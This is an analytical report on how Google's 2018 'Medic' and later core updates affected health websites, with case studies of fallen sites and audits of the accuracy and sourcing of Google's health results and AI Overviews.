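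A stricter setting used only for medical searches would produce much the same charts as a general ranking change, so ranking data can't distinguish the two. Google's silence about the details doesn't help either, because the company withholds them from everyone to make its results harder to manipulate.

The falls of the lyrics and coupon sites show that the update went "beyond its target" only if the target was health, and Google said it had not targeted any subject. The claim makes more sense if it means that a sound medical page fell and a worse one took its place, which would be a bad result whatever Google intended. Showing this requires someone with medical knowledge to read both pages, and none of the firms or consultants did so systematically.

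Google's statement that there is "nothing wrong" with pages that fall is a polite thing to tell angry site owners. But if it is true, a fall in August 2018 is not evidence that a site's medical information was poor.

### Later updates that reversed some losses

The first partial reversal came within about two months. In autumn 2018, SISTRIX saw visibility charts shaped like a "u" or an "n", as sites regained what they had lost in August or lost what they had gained. In some cases the second change exactly mirrored the first. LloydsPharmacy and the skin clinic chain sk:n recovered, while Diet Doctor and the private hospital group BMI Healthcare fell back. But other sites fell both times, so SISTRIX concluded that Google had not just undone the August update.

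The core update of March 2019 brought more reversals. Searchmetrics said that most of the sites losing visibility in its American data had been winners in August, and its founder, Marcus Tober, thought Google had "reverted some changes". However, the biggest losers on its list were magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, not health sites. RankRanger's spokesman, Mordy Oberstein, disagreed and saw too little evidence in individual sites or sectors to call the update a reversal, according to Search Engine Land's *Early data on Google March 2019 Core Update show an interesting pattern* (2019). When asked, Google said only that it was "constantly improving" its algorithms and would "build forward", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2019).

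In British results, 75% of a sample of winners and 70% of the losers had also moved in the big updates of 2018, according to SISTRIX's *The first core algorithm update of the year is rolling* (2019). A "reversal" could be only partial. The visibility of draxe.com rose by 50% in March, the largest gain on the list, but only from 4.23 to 6.33. It had been 28.74 on 3 August 2018 and was still 22.61 three days later, so most of the fall came after the first days of the update. The South African site health24.com, an August winner, lost 17% in March but still had more than twice the visibility it had in early August.

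In Search Engine Land's *SEOs show mixed results following Google March 2019 core update* (2019), Schwartz also reported that 56% of the site owners who answered a question about recoveries had seen one from an earlier core update. Only 33% of respondents said the March update had helped them, while 58% said it had hurt. Both results can be true only if many of the recoveries came before March or far fewer people answered the question about recovery. Many of those who recovered said they had done nothing to cause it. Schwartz glanced through every site and saw no obvious pattern of low quality among those that fell.

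SISTRIX's *March 2019 Core Update. How big is Big?* (2019) covers the longest period of these analyses, with 24,000 winning and losing sites across six core updates and five countries. The August 2018 update was the largest of the six. About 60% of the sites had moved in at least two updates and more than a quarter in at least three, with no consistent pattern of gains following losses. SISTRIX inferred that Google was "not convinced" these sites offered the best content. It is at least as likely that Google kept changing how it measured quality, and that sites near the borderline moved each time. The difference matters to a clinic or charity, which can correct bad advice but may have nothing to correct if its site fell because a measurement changed.

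### Strzelecki's 21 websites

*Google Medical Update* (Strzelecki, 2020) is the academic study that deals most directly with the update. Strzelecki set out to explain why Google was reducing the visibility of health websites, and studied 21 of them in ten European countries. Strzelecki took visibility estimates from the tracking firm Ahrefs for four dates, starting two days before the update, and set each site's starting value to 100.

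| Date | Median visibility | Mean visibility | Sites above their starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2018 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 January 2019 | 70 | 77.57 | 6 |
| 1 June 2019 | 52 | 51.43 | 1 |
| 30 November 2019 | 58 | 53.57 | 0 |

The last column comes from the site-by-site figures. Strzelecki writes that five sites had risen by January 2019, but his table shows six, including a Greek site that had doubled.

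Some of these losses were heavy, but the sample can't show what share of health sites the update harmed, because Strzelecki looked for sites that had potentially been harmed. He searched Google for "google medical update" within each country's web domain and collected such sites from the top 20 results. He calls it a convenience sample and says that two sites per country can't represent the field. He had no comparison group of other health sites or of sites on other subjects.

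The median also gives each site equal weight, regardless of size. The 21 sites' combined estimated traffic fell by only about 9% between July and January, because several of the largest sites grew. The estimates also vary widely between snapshots. The Romanian site csid.ro rose by 69%, then lost more than four-fifths of its traffic, then nearly quadrupled. The August update can't explain all of that, and the gaps of five or six months between snapshots are long enough to include several other changes by Google, including those SISTRIX recorded in the autumn and in March.

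Strzelecki concludes that the sites fell because they did not meet Google's high ranking criteria. Since Google keeps those criteria secret, he assumed rather than measured that low-quality content was the main reason, and he lists this assumption among the study's weaknesses. He looked through the sites by hand and wrote that most offered "pseudo therapies" or health tips without scientific support. That may well be right for many of them, but he reports no quality score for any site, so a reader can't check whether the worse ones fell further.

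One of the 21 was bmihealthcare.co.uk, the site of the hospital group BMI Healthcare. Its estimated traffic fell by a third, from 93,293 visits a month to 62,312 by January 2019, and had barely recovered by November. A hospital group's site is an odd choice for a sample that Strzelecki treats as low in quality. It is also a poor example of harm from the August update, because SISTRIX had counted it among the sites that gained in August and then fell in the autumn. The study had no snapshot between July and January, so it could not have shown the rise.

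Other writers have since cited the study without mentioning these limits. *Brave New Healthcare*, a review of digital medicine in the United States, cites it as finding that Google "has been limiting the visibility of these medical sites" since August 2018. The figures show only that 21 sites, chosen because they had probably lost visibility, had all lost some by the end of 2019.

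## Case reports of legitimate health sites that fell

Ranking data can show that a site fell, but not whether its medical information was good. Three publishers with a strong claim to legitimacy have described their own falls: a teaching site run by emergency physicians, a nutrition site that summarises research, and an online abortion service. Only the teaching site fell in August 2018, the month of the Medic update. The other two fell in June 2019 and May 2020, so they are evidence about core updates in general. Most of the figures come from the sites' owners, who had the best data but also had a grievance.

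### Life in the Fast Lane, August 2018

Life in the Fast Lane (LITFL) is a free teaching site for doctors in emergency medicine and intensive care. In *Blogging about Blogs*, Llewellyn called it the largest site of its kind in the world. Mike Cadogan, an emergency physician in Western Australia, co-founded it and runs the technical side.

About six weeks after the August 2018 update, LITFL's *Google Medic Update* (2018) reported that the site's readership had fallen from 3 million a month to 500,000, mainly because visits from Google had dropped by 75%. The 3 million probably counts page views rather than people, since twelve teaching sites in the same field together had about 18.7 million visits in 2016, or 1.6 million a month, according to *Free Open Access Medical Education (FOAM) in Emergency Medicine*.

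LITFL's two figures are inconsistent. A fall from 3 million readers to 500,000 is 83%, but losing 75% of its Google readers would have left at least 750,000, even if Google had sent all 3 million. Either the figures are rough (LITFL called its own analysis crude) or the site was also losing readers who didn't come from Google.

A site move might explain LITFL's fall. LITFL wrote that the sites it reviewed had made no significant change to their content or structure, but at around the same time it told readers in its weekly review that it was changing its web address and upgrading its publishing software. In a comment below the review, Cadogan said he had moved 850 of 8,500 posts so far. LITFL later explained that hackers had filled the old server with malicious code. By 341 days after the attack, the team had rewritten and moved over 5,000 pages and was only halfway through.

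Google advises site owners in *How to move a site* to change the address, the software and the layout one at a time, and warns in *Change of Address tool* that a site that moves and redesigns together will probably lose some traffic. Search Engine Roundtable reported in January 2018 that Google also takes longer to process a site moved in parts than one moved all at once.

A site that changes its address can lose as much as LITFL did. PainScience.com, a site about pain and its treatment, moved to a new address in November 2014 after weeks of preparation and a consultant's review. Writerly's *A domain move disaster* describes how the site lost 80% of its search traffic over a few days and 90% by Christmas, then recovered to about half. The owner never found the cause. Consultants recommend checking whether a site has also fallen on Bing, because a site that falls on both search engines probably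 has a fault of its own. PainScience complicates that check because its position on Bing didn't change, yet the move still seems to have triggered its fall on Google.

The August update may well have caused much of LITFL's loss, since the site's popularity ranking dropped at about the same time. But the fall from 3 million to 500,000 does not measure the update's effect.

The team finished the rebuild in 2019 and cut 10,000 posts to about 6,000, according to LITFL's *Time for a change* (2019). Cadogan's posts now end with his degrees and the name of his hospital. LITFL doesn't seem to have published figures showing whether its search traffic returned. If traffic did return, the new address, the cut in posts and the added credentials could each explain it.

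### Credentials on four teaching sites

LITFL's account compares four emergency medicine sites. ALiEM and REBEL EM displayed their authors' credentials, publications, contact details and verified social media accounts, and documented peer review, while LITFL and St Emlyn's did not. LITFL described one of its authors as a nice bloke who was too tall, and St Emlyn's seemed to have removed its author profiles. In the six weeks after the update, ALiEM and REBEL EM did well in a public ranking of website popularity, while the other two did badly.

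This is what one would expect if Google had begun to reward visible credentials, but it is also quite likely to happen by luck. If credentials made no difference and two of the four sites were going to fall anyway, the two without credentials would be the ones to fall one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two sites from four. LITFL also appears to have judged the credentials after seeing the rankings, which makes a neat match easier to find.

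The two fallen sites were also not independent. In *Behind the Scenes at St Emlyn's*, May wrote in 2015 that St Emlyn's shared a server managed by Cadogan with other medical blogs, and that hackers had just knocked most of them offline. If St Emlyn's was still on that server in 2018, one attack or technical fault could have hurt both sites.

So the comparison is a reason to investigate credentials, but little more. A larger study of later updates, Zyppy's *Winning & Losing Big Google Updates*, did not support the idea. It examined 50 sites that had gained or lost traffic in 2023 and found that author boxes, the short biographies beside articles, did not explain which sites gained traffic. Google's systems had changed a lot by then, so this doesn't settle what happened in 2018.

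### Examine.com, June 2019

Examine.com summarises research on nutrition and supplements. It carries no advertising and earns its income by selling guides. In July 2019, co-founder and nutrition researcher Kamal Patel (2019) wrote that an update about a month earlier had "essentially wiped us out". Regular readers were writing in to say they could no longer find the site on Google.

That date matches the core update that began on 3 June 2019 and finished by 8 June, according to Marie Haynes Consulting (2019). The firm's later article, *Is Google suppressing alternative health sites?*, lists Examine among the sites with massive drops at that update, based on SEMrush estimates. British data in SISTRIX's *The Fall of Examine.com* confirm that the site had almost vanished from the results. However, SISTRIX was responding to Patel's post and dated the latest loss to "a few days ago", so there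 may have been a second drop in July.

Patel said that Google had cut the site's traffic by roughly 90% over two and a half years, so the decline had started much earlier, at about the beginning of 2017. A decline that long probably has several causes. SISTRIX pointed out that Google was answering more questions directly on its results page, which would reduce visits to any reference site. Patel also mentioned fixing "little site issues", but he thought none of them could explain the fall.

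SISTRIX said Examine exceeded every requirement in the raters' guidelines. Patel pointed to the site's named team, its list of more than 55,000 references, and a *New York Times* fitness guide that had relied on Examine for its section on supplements. This suggests that a rater would have scored the site well, but it is weaker evidence that the pages were accurate, since neither SISTRIX nor Patel reported an outside check of them. Marie Haynes Consulting grouped Examine with sites that potentially contradicted scientific consensus, but gave no example of an Examine page that did.

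Examine still had over a million visitors a month in July 2019 and kept operating. Patel hoped Google would eventually adjust its systems and rank the site highly again. The site doesn't seem to have later reported whether this happened.

### Women on Web, May 2020

Women on Web connects people with doctors who can supply abortion pills, mainly in countries that ban or restrict abortion. Its staff includes licensed doctors, and it has published more than 20 scientific papers on the outcomes of its service.

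Google released a core update on 4 May 2020. Later that month, Hassard (2020), in *Google Core Update*, a post on the Women on Web blog, put the site's loss of traffic at 90%. The organisation's executive director, Venny Ala-Siurua, put the May 2020 loss at 80% in a post for Women on Web after another update in November 2021. Ala-Siurua had earlier told *The Independent* that the site had 50,000 visitors a day before the May 2020 update and 10,000 a day in May (Oppenheim, *Women's health around world put at risk due to Google's algorithm*).

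The 80% figure is better because it is supported by counts. The 90% figure could reflect an early low point or be a loose estimate. The organisation is not always careful with its figures. Hassard wrote in *Digital Redlining of Abortion Access and Women on Web* that the organisation gave over 60,000 women a year the means to have an abortion, while Ala-Siurua counted just over 100,000 abortions since 2005.

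Censorship is another possible explanation. OONI, a non-profit that documents internet blocking, reported in *Abortion Access Denied* that Brazil, Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Türkiye were blocking the site in 2019. These blocks certainly reduced its traffic, but they would not explain a worldwide overnight fall in the week of a core update. The pandemic is a more serious complication. Ala-Siurua described a surge in demand when Covid arrived, just before the fall, so the 50,000 figure may have been unusually high. If the site normally had 35,000 visitors a day (an invented figure), the underlying fall was 71%.

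Even so, the update is a more convincing cause here than in the other two cases. Another health site reported a loss at the same time. In *Google strikes again!*, Ingraham wrote that PainScience.com had suffered its third major setback in a decade on 5 May, apparently also in 2020.

In December 2020 Women on Web received only 30% of the inquiries it had received early that year. Its traffic fell sharply again from 17 November 2021. The organisation still helps people obtain pills online.

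Ala-Siurua said that large, established government services had taken the site's place at the top of the results. According to Oppenheim, these services' sites do not explain to women in countries with restrictive laws how to find an abortion service. If both are right, less useful pages replaced a sound one. Neither account lists the searches and the pages that appeared before and after, so no one can check how often this happened.

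### Mercola and other sites that promoted unproven treatments

Joseph Mercola is a doctor who runs a large alternative health site, and medical and regulatory bodies have widely criticised his claims. Mercola (2019) wrote that his traffic from Google had dropped by approximately 99% since the June 2019 update. SISTRIX's *From Dr. Mercola to Dr. Dolittle* gives an outside estimate that the site lost 85% of its visibility over 24 months, starting with a 22% loss in June 2017. The figures are not directly comparable, because one measures traffic and the other visibility, over different periods. Like Examine, Mercola's site had been declining long before the update blamed for its losses.

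Several similar sites fell in 2019. In *Google Radically Restricts the Flow of Information on Alternative Healthcare*, Goldman reports that Andrew Weil's site fell 66%, GreenMedInfo lost 81% of its visibility and MindBodyGreen fell 55%. Goldman edits Holistic Primary Care, whose own site lost 77% of its visitors over ten days that March.

SelfHacked is harder to classify. Its founder, Cohen, said in *Google is censoring your health information* that scientists wrote its articles and medical professionals reviewed them. Marie Haynes Consulting agreed that the site had authoritative authors and thorough references. But the firm also found an article that praised hydrogen water and sold it, although there is no scientific consensus that hydrogen water benefits people.

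| Site | Fall | Reported loss | Credentials and references | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITFL | August 2018 | 83% of readership | Few on display | Teaching material by emergency physicians |
| Examine.com | June 2019 | About 90% over two and a half years | Named team, over 55,000 references | Summaries of research |
| Women on Web | May 2020 | 80% or 90% of traffic | Licensed doctors on staff | Abortion pills by post |
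| SelfHacked | June 2019 | 94% of traffic | Scientific authors, medical reviewers | Cited studies, some doubtful claims |
| Mercola | June 2019 | 99% of Google traffic | A named doctor | Unproven treatments |

The sound sites differ from the unsound ones in whether their medical content is accurate, and judging that takes medical knowledge and time. A stranger couldn't tell them apart with a quick check. Credentials would, if anything, mislead, because Mercola is a doctor and LITFL had the least information about its authors. References don't help either, since SelfHacked had plenty. Whether a site sells things is also no guide, because Examine sold guides and SelfHacked sold hydrogen water.

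All five sites in this comparison fell, so it can't rule out a feature that separates them from sites that survived, even if that feature can't separate good medicine from bad.

### How a sound site could fall

Google's systems rely on signals because machines can't tell whether content is accurate, according to a 2019 tweet by Danny Sullivan that Marie Haynes Consulting reported. A sound site with weak signals can therefore rank below a worse one. In every case here, we can only guess which signals were weak.

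The raters' guidelines make it plausible that missing credentials caused LITFL's fall, but the only direct evidence is the four-site comparison. Missing credentials also can't explain Examine's fall, since Examine told readers who its team was and how it checked its work.

Patel and SISTRIX both thought that Examine fell because it resembled the sites Google was trying to lower. Supplements attract many dishonest sellers, and software might struggle to distinguish a page that assesses a supplement from one that promotes it. Marie Haynes Consulting suggested that software could identify the claim in a page's title or text and compare it with what trusted medical sites say. If too many of a site's pages disagreed with them, Google would multiply the whole site's score by a fraction. Suppose a site scoring 1,000 just beats a rival scoring 980. A multiplier of 0.5 would cut its score to 500 and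 drop it far down the results for every medical search.

This method would have trouble with topics the trusted sites don't cover. When the firm looked for the Mayo Clinic's view of hydrogen water, it found only an article on alkaline water, a different product. A site like Examine, which covers obscure supplements, would have this problem all the time. The firm said this was a theory. It had also set aside the possibility that Google trained its systems on raters' scores, because Sullivan had told it in 2018 that Google did not. The antitrust record later showed that Google had trained some ranking models this way, but did not show that it was doing so when Sullivan spoke.

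Mercola's site is one piece of evidence that the subject mattered. SISTRIX found that his pages on pet health held up much better than his articles on human health, so that after the update he was competing mainly with pet sites. Since the same person owned both sets of pages, the difference could mean that Google judged human medicine more strictly, but it could also mean that the pet pages were better or had weaker competition.

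Women on Web most likely fell in Google's rankings because of its distance from official institutions. A Google spokesperson told *The Independent* that sites demonstrating authoritativeness are less likely to publish false information, and that Google tries to build systems that identify signs of authoritativeness. The statement confirms that Google prefers such sites, but not that this preference caused the site's fall.

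Hassard described one way Google could have underrated an abortion service. Google suggests that site owners ask whether a reader would want to bookmark a page, share it or recommend it to a friend. A woman seeking an illegal abortion may not be able to do any of these safely. If Google's signals depend on links and public recommendations, the service will look less trusted than it is. Official standing did not protect the hospital group BMI Healthcare, which also lost a third of its estimated traffic in the second half of 2018. The teaching blogs ALiEM and REBEL EM seem to have done well.

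A site can also fall if Google changes its view of what searchers want, without any judgement of the site's quality. Someone who types "abortion pill" may want to obtain one, learn the law or read about side effects. If Google decides that most people want general information, a government page will rise and a provider's page will fall. Ala-Siurua offered an explanation of this kind, and it is compatible with Google's statement that core updates aim to improve relevance. LITFL, which writes for doctors, could have fallen for the same reason if Google decided that most people searching for medical terms were patients. No one has tested this explanation for any of the three sites.

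### What owners could do about it

None of these owners could appeal. Google did not tell them that a core update had demoted their sites, or why, and it said in August 2018 that there was no "fix" beyond building good content. Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2018) reported that this advice upset owners who believed their content was already good. Google also warned that an improved site might not recover until the next broad core update, and that improvements did not guarantee recovery. Owners could use Search Console, Google's free reporting tool, to compare their traffic before and after an update, but not to find out why it had fallen.

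Sites that broke Google's rules could get more explanation than sites that didn't. When Google removed the alternative health site Natural News from its results in 2017, it said in a statement reprinted by The NESS (2017) that it may take "manual action" against sites that violate its guidelines. Google says it may alert the owner through Search Console when it blocks a site for this reason, whereas Patel had to guess the cause of the drop.

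Site owners responded in different ways. Women on Web asked supporters to share its links and donate towards rebuilding. SelfHacked began charging $8 a month for access to its articles. Goldman's magazine registered its site with Bing, DuckDuckGo and more than a dozen other search engines, and regained roughly 20% of its lost traffic in 90 days. Others hired consultants, whose full reviews could take two weeks. Hassard asked why non-profits should have to spend what little they have on convincing people of their expertise.

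It is hard to say whether any of this effort improved a site's Google ranking. Barry Schwartz's site, Search Engine Roundtable, fell in the May 2020 update. He changed nothing, out of curiosity, and its traffic came back with the next core update that December, as he reported in *We Recovered With The Google December 2020 Core Update* (2020). That same month, Women on Web was still getting less than a third of its earlier inquiries.

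## Audits of search results and AI Overviews

The losses of sites such as LITFL and Women on Web would be easier to accept if patients got better information in return. Nobody seems to have published the study needed to find out, in which doctors would grade the top pages in Google's health results from before and after August 2018. Strzelecki came closest, but he tracked the visibility of 21 sites and only assumed that their content was poor.

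### Ordinary health results

One search, "vaccines autism", does have a baseline. Arif, Al-Jefri and colleagues studied the pages that Google returned for it in *Fake News or Weak Science?* (2018). *Online Information of COVID-19* dates their searches to between June and September 2017. Some of the same researchers repeated the search in June 2019 or later for Ghezzi, Bannister and colleagues' *Online Information of Vaccines* (2020), but they compared search engines with one another, not with the 2017 results.

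Ghezzi and colleagues took the first 30 results from each search engine and sorted the pages by their stance on vaccines. They counted a page as anti-vaccine if it called for more research into a link with autism, because readers tend to take that to mean vaccines haven't been proved safe. In English, Google.com returned no anti-vaccine pages and Google's British version returned two. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, returned five, Bing and Yahoo seven each, and the privacy-focused Mojeek 16. Google also returned the fewest in French. In Italian and Spanish, its local versions returned three each, fewer than any rival, though the differences were not statistically significant.

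The researchers wanted to know whether search engines that protect privacy give worse results. That seems doubtful, since Bing and Yahoo don't market themselves on privacy and did about as badly as DuckDuckGo. A stricter health standard at Google would explain the result better, and Ghezzi and colleagues point to the raters' guidelines. However, few health questions attract as much scrutiny as the one about vaccines and autism, so Google had a strong reason to get it right.

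*Quality of Online Information on Multiple Myeloma Available for Laypersons* compares websites about this blood cancer found through Google, Bing and Yahoo. Results from the three search engines did not differ significantly on standard quality scores. But those scores mostly reflect how well a publisher documents a page, so the sites could still differ in accuracy.

Studies that follow results over time don't show much improvement either. *Quality of Web-Based Sickle Cell Disease Resources for Health Care Transition* compares sites from 2018 and 2021. A general score for patient information fell from 56.8 to 51.6, while a score for covering the right topics rose from 20.8 to 30.1. The three-year gap is too long to isolate the effect of one update.

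Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google completed three core updates in that time. Only about a third of the pages reappeared from one round to the next, yet the average quality score of the sites rose only from 0.782 to 0.792. This suggests that Google can replace most of its results without making them much more reliable. The searches came from social media posts on many subjects, so health results may have behaved differently.

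Ranking well also takes skill in search engine optimisation (designing a page so that it ranks higher), which has nothing to do with medicine. *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* (Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski, 2022) compared 337 optimised pages with 200 non-optimised ones, which software had identified in Google results for 15 common diseases. The optimised pages ranked higher, at an average position of 35 against 41. Doctors' offices and clinics made up 39% of the non-optimised pages, while commercial information was the largest group among the optimised ones.

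Fifty laypeople and 11 medical librarians then rated samples of the pages. Both groups rated the non-optimised pages higher for expertise, with the librarians giving them 77 out of 100, against 67 for the optimised ones. But this was the only significant difference among seven criteria, and with a p-value of 0.044 it could easily be due to chance. The librarians, who are not doctors, gave almost equal scores for accuracy, at 71 and 69. The software also counted every news site as optimised. The study is better evidence that clinics neglect optimisation than that their pages are more accurate.

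### The Northwestern audit

The best recent evidence concerns AI Overviews and comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The Northwestern University team took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and entered them into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. For each question, they saved the AI Overview, the pages it cited and the first five ordinary results, excluding videos.

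Their main percentages have different denominators, which are easy to lose when people quote them.

| Finding | Result | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| An Overview appeared | 96.4% | All 3,611 questions |
| The Overview cited a top-five result | 44.4% | 14,443 readable top-five results |
| A cited page supported the statement | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction | 12,175 cited statements that the team could check |
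| A factual statement had no citation | 20.8% | All 24,060 statements |
| Accuracy | 54.2% | Accuracy points available, averaged over 3,016 Overviews |
| Completeness | 21.6% | Completeness points available, averaged over 2,922 Overviews |
| The Overview made a claim physicians had warned against | 22.2% | 2,065 Overviews whose rubrics listed such a claim |

AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of HealthBench questions, well above the 60% and 82% that other studies found for health searches. HealthBench questions are long, with a median of 31 words, and long searches trigger Overviews more often than short ones such as "flu symptoms".

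Overviews with citations had 8.5 of them on average, enough to include all five top ordinary results, but only 27% of the readable pages they cited were in the top five. At those rates, a page in the top five has less than an even chance of being cited, though a sound site that has fallen to ninth place can still be cited.

### How good the sources were

Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages on two established checklists. One was a set of four criteria for judging online health information, published by the medical journal *JAMA* in 1997. The other was HONcode, a code of conduct that its creators used to certify health sites, from which the team kept two principles. A program checked every page for signs of each criterion.

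| Criterion | What earned a pass | Overview sources | Top five results |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA authorship | A named person with credentials, or a trusted domain | 50% | 50% |
| JAMA attribution | References or outside links | 48% | 49% |
| JAMA disclosure | A disclosure statement or a link to a policy | 32% | 35% |
| JAMA currency | A visible date | 63% | 65% |
| HONcode authority | A credentialed author or reviewer, or an official or academic publisher | 59% | 64% |
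| HONcode complementarity | Wording that presents the page as a supplement to a doctor | 58% | 59% |

The Overviews' sources did statistically significantly worse on disclosure, currency, attribution and authority. But with more than 3,000 questions, even very small differences become significant, and the largest gap was five percentage points. The gap in authority is consistent with the sites that appeared in each set. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the Overviews' citations, and the British National Health Service supplied 3.1% and 1.5%. WebMD had a larger share in the Overviews, 2.0% compared with 1.4%. The US National Institutes of Health was the most common source in both, at about 12%.

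The comparison may make the Overviews look better than they are. The team excluded videos because the program had no text to score, and YouTube was the most cited domain in the German study of health Overviews. They also excluded Reddit and Quora threads, which they could not retrieve properly.

None of the six criteria tests whether a medical statement is true. The invented fever page signed "Maria" would fail on authorship and authority, while a hospital page with an outdated dose would pass both. This is partly by design, since any government site passes on authority without a named author, and any of 476 domains on a National Library of Medicine list passes on authorship. A result set with more official sites will score higher on authority whatever the pages contain, so citing that score as proof that official sites are better would be circular.

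### Support for the statements

The team measured grounding with HallOumi, a program that checks whether a source supports a statement. They treated each paragraph or bullet point in an Overview as one statement. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. One Overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the cited pages gave that advice.

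HallOumi undercounted supported statements. When people checked 100 statements, they found support for 67, of which HallOumi had marked 51 (76.1%) as supported. It also wrongly marked 3 of the 33 unsupported statements (9.1%) as supported. If the true rate of support is *p*, HallOumi's reported rate should be 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the reported 0.471 gives a corrected rate of about 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the plausible range is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

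A statement rated unsupported can still be true, because HallOumi checked each statement only against the pages linked to it and would count a correct statement with the wrong link as unsupported. The share of unsupported claims also depends on the questions and the judge. Agnoli and colleagues report that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that sources failed to support only 11% of claims in answers to non-medical searches. Those questions were simpler, and a language model judged the claims.

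### Accuracy, completeness and predictable errors

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared each Overview with its physician-written rubric. One rubric item adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost, 89% were for omissions and only 11% for errors, so an accuracy score of 54.2% does not mean that 45.8% of the statements were wrong. The rubric's accuracy score is largely a second measure of completeness. The completeness score itself was even lower, because Overviews averaged 283 words and often omitted steps, caveats or warning signs that physicians wanted.

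The 22.2% is a better guide to false statements. Physicians had listed at least one specific claim to avoid in the rubrics for 2,065 Overviews, and about 459 of those Overviews made such a claim. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The category covers inaccurate as well as potentially harmful claims, so some of the 459 may be wrong without being dangerous. The 459 make up 13% of all the Overviews in the study, but the share with a serious error could be higher because the other rubrics didn't list claims to avoid.

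A general check for false information missed many of these errors. AI Overviews passed the check 93.4% of the time, but 28% of those that passed still made a claim that their own rubric warned against. Graders find far more errors when they know what to look for than when they only ask whether anything is wrong, a problem that quality raters also face.

Overviews did much better in emergencies. On 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, they told people to seek care with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time. They failed to do so on about 21 questions, and any one of those failures could matter more than dozens of omissions in other answers.

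### Why good sources did not mean good answers

The most important finding for a stricter standard is that an Overview's sources were almost unrelated to the quality of its answer. Agnoli and colleagues measured answer quality with the combined score for accuracy and completeness. They tested its relationship to the sources with Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when two rankings are unrelated.

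Overviews with higher HONcode scores gave slightly better answers (ρ = 0.10), and those with higher JAMA scores gave slightly worse ones (ρ = −0.05). Both correlations were statistically significant, but a ρ of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings. Grounding had no detectable relationship with the combined score or with accuracy alone (ρ = 0.01 for both). The 320 Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

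The researchers offer three explanations, which could all be true at once. The cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, in which case following them closely wouldn't help. Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, possibly from the same pages, or it may write the answer first and then find links that fit. Separating these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search, which the researchers did not do.

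The scores of the Overviews without citations seem to support the idea that Gemini relies on its training. But Overviews on long questions lacked citations more often, so the Overviews with and without citations answered different mixes of questions.

The measures may also be too crude to reveal a relationship. The average Overview with citations had only about four statements that HallOumi could check, and HallOumi's judgements differed from people's on 19 of the 100 test statements. More importantly, the rubric score mostly penalises omissions, while grounding concerns only what an answer includes, so an Overview could follow its sources faithfully and still leave out half of what a physician wanted. A regulator would need to know whether the unsupported statements in these Overviews were false more often than the supported ones, but nobody has checked this yet.

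Pages with visible authors, dates and disclosures did not lead to better answers across nearly 3,000 Overviews. This result on credentials is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with the case reports, in which Mercola's site had a named doctor and LITFL displayed few credentials. A regulator could require pages to show authors, dates and disclosures and see no change in accuracy.

### Limits of the audit

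Agnoli and colleagues showed that Overviews fall well short of what physicians want. They did not grade the ordinary results for accuracy, so they did not show that the top five pages do any better. A parent who reads only the first result might miss as much as one who reads only the Overview.

Software did almost all of the scoring, and some of the checks on it were limited. The team checked the source scores by comparing the program's judgements with people's on 29 pages from three pilot questions. The judgements matched 84% of the time overall but only 76% for authority, the criterion with the biggest gap between AI Overviews and ordinary results.

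GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another, but the test covered only general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question, and the team had no physician grades for those.

HealthBench's rubrics also suit chatbots better than search summaries because physicians wrote them for somewhat longer answers. Longer Overviews scored slightly higher (ρ = 0.14). For 1,445 conversations with several turns, the team joined the user's messages into a single search, which few people would type. When the team reran the analysis on only single questions of 44 words or fewer, the combined score barely rose, from 39.3% to 39.6%. The unusual searches therefore don't explain the low scores, but the use of rubrics written for longer answers might.

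### The Guardian's investigation and Google's reply

In January 2026 the *Guardian* showed health Overviews to charities and medical experts, and Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises the results. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Another wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind found very dangerous advice in some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders.

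The *Guardian* also looked at searches for the normal range of liver blood tests. The Overviews listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Someone with serious liver disease might conclude they were well. The numbers could all be right for some patients, so this is an error of omission, like most errors in the Northwestern audit.

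These examples can't show how often Overviews go wrong, because reporters chose the searches and had no reason to publish the good answers. But people with specialist knowledge read the answers in these examples, which didn't happen in the audit.

Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the Overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It told Gizmodo for *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples, and that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites.

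Google may be right about some of the screenshots, but its defence doesn't explain the other instances. Reputable links are also weak evidence of a good answer, because sources were a poor predictor of answer quality in the audit. The *Guardian* found that repeating a search could produce a different summary, so an outsider often can't check what a patient saw. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that this is a general problem, since no record exists outside the company when an AI answer harms someone, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

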